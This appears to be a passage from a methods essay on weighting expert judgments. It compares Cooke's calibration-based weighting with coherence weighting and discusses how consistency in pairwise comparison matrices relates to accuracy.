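In Cooke's method, experts give a range for each quantity instead of a single number, by stating the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They also answer calibration questions from their own field whose true values the analyst knows. About one true value in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If five out of ten do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries.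 The weight combines this calibration score with a score for narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. The second score plays the same role as discrimination does for Weiss and Shanteau. Experts who do badly enough on calibration get no weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) analysed 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and found that weighting experts by performance gave better point predictions than weighting them equally. Collins and colleagues consider the gains from coherence weighting comparable to those from Cooke's method. However, the two sets of gains were measured on different tasks and with different measures, and Collins and colleagues' largest gains came from the most favourable settings.

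Weighting experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers can catch errors that leave their answers perfectly consistent. An expert who compresses ratios will also understate the known ones, and a panel with mistaken beliefs about rainfall would have made errors on a few cities with known rainfall. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) similarly define skill as the correlation between a judge's predictions and the outcomes. They show that some set of weights chosen in advance can always make a crowd wise by their definition, even where a simple average does not.

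Accuracy also seems to carry over from one question to the next better than coherence does. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) report in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that people who have forecast accurately in the past tend to continue to do so. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) rank past accuracy above every other predictor, including coherence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

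Weighting experts by accuracy requires questions with known answers, which can be hard to find. Forecasts can be checked within months, and engineers can be tested on measured failure rates, but the importance of reputation relative to cost has no known value. Coherence weighting needs only a few logically related answers from each expert, which is its main attraction where no true values are available.

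### From probabilities to ratios

Repair has the same geometry for comparison matrices as for probabilities, but its benefit differs. Replacing a matrix with the nearest consistent one moves the answers, taken together on a logarithmic scale, closer to the true ratios. However, it does not change the geometric-mean weights, which are what the analyst wants, whereas a forecaster's repaired probabilities are the final product. Analysts who use the geometric mean therefore do not get the gains from repair that all these researchers found, and only the gains from weighting could carry over.

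The addition rule exposes people who answer 0.5 to everything, but pairwise comparisons have no equivalent rule, because a matrix of 1s is always consistent. To detect an expert who calls everything equal, the analyst has to add outside information, such as two objects whose sizes differ by a known factor.

The argument that coherence is part of being right applies poorly to comparison matrices. The turtle task supplied correct numbers to calculate with, but an expert comparing quantities starts from their own beliefs, and multiplying mistaken ratios correctly gives another mistaken ratio. The remaining reason to give consistent experts more weight is that consistency can be a sign of knowledge. It is probably a weaker sign for ratios than for facts, because somebody who knows who first walked on the moon is certain of it, but somebody who knows a market well may still waver between two and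 three when asked how many times larger one firm is than another.

Analysts who use consistency as a sign of knowledge should keep related comparisons apart and avoid software that warns experts of contradictions as they type. It is unclear whether spacing matters in a short questionnaire. In the Budapest experiment, the order of the questions did not affect the CR, but nobody checked whether it affected how well the CR predicted accuracy.

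When an expert fills in several matrices, such as one for the criteria and one for the options under each criterion, the analyst can give the expert a separate share for each matrix or one share for all of them. The probability experiments support separate shares, since coherence best predicted accuracy on the same questions. But a matrix with four objects has only three surplus answers, and shares based on three answers are mostly noise if the experts are about equally good. Averaging s² over an expert's matrices gives a steadier estimate, but it assumes that an expert who is careful about prices is equally careful about risk.

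An analyst could test this weighting directly on the distances, probabilities and rainfall figures that Bernasconi's students compared. The analyst would draw panels of five or ten students, combine each panel's judgments with equal shares and with inverse-variance shares, and compare both results with the true values. Wedley's correlations suggest that weighting would help for distances, perhaps a little for probabilities, and not for rainfall, where the CR was unrelated to accuracy. The analyst would have to fix the floor under s² before looking at the true values, because a floor chosen afterwards could make almost any weighting scheme look good.
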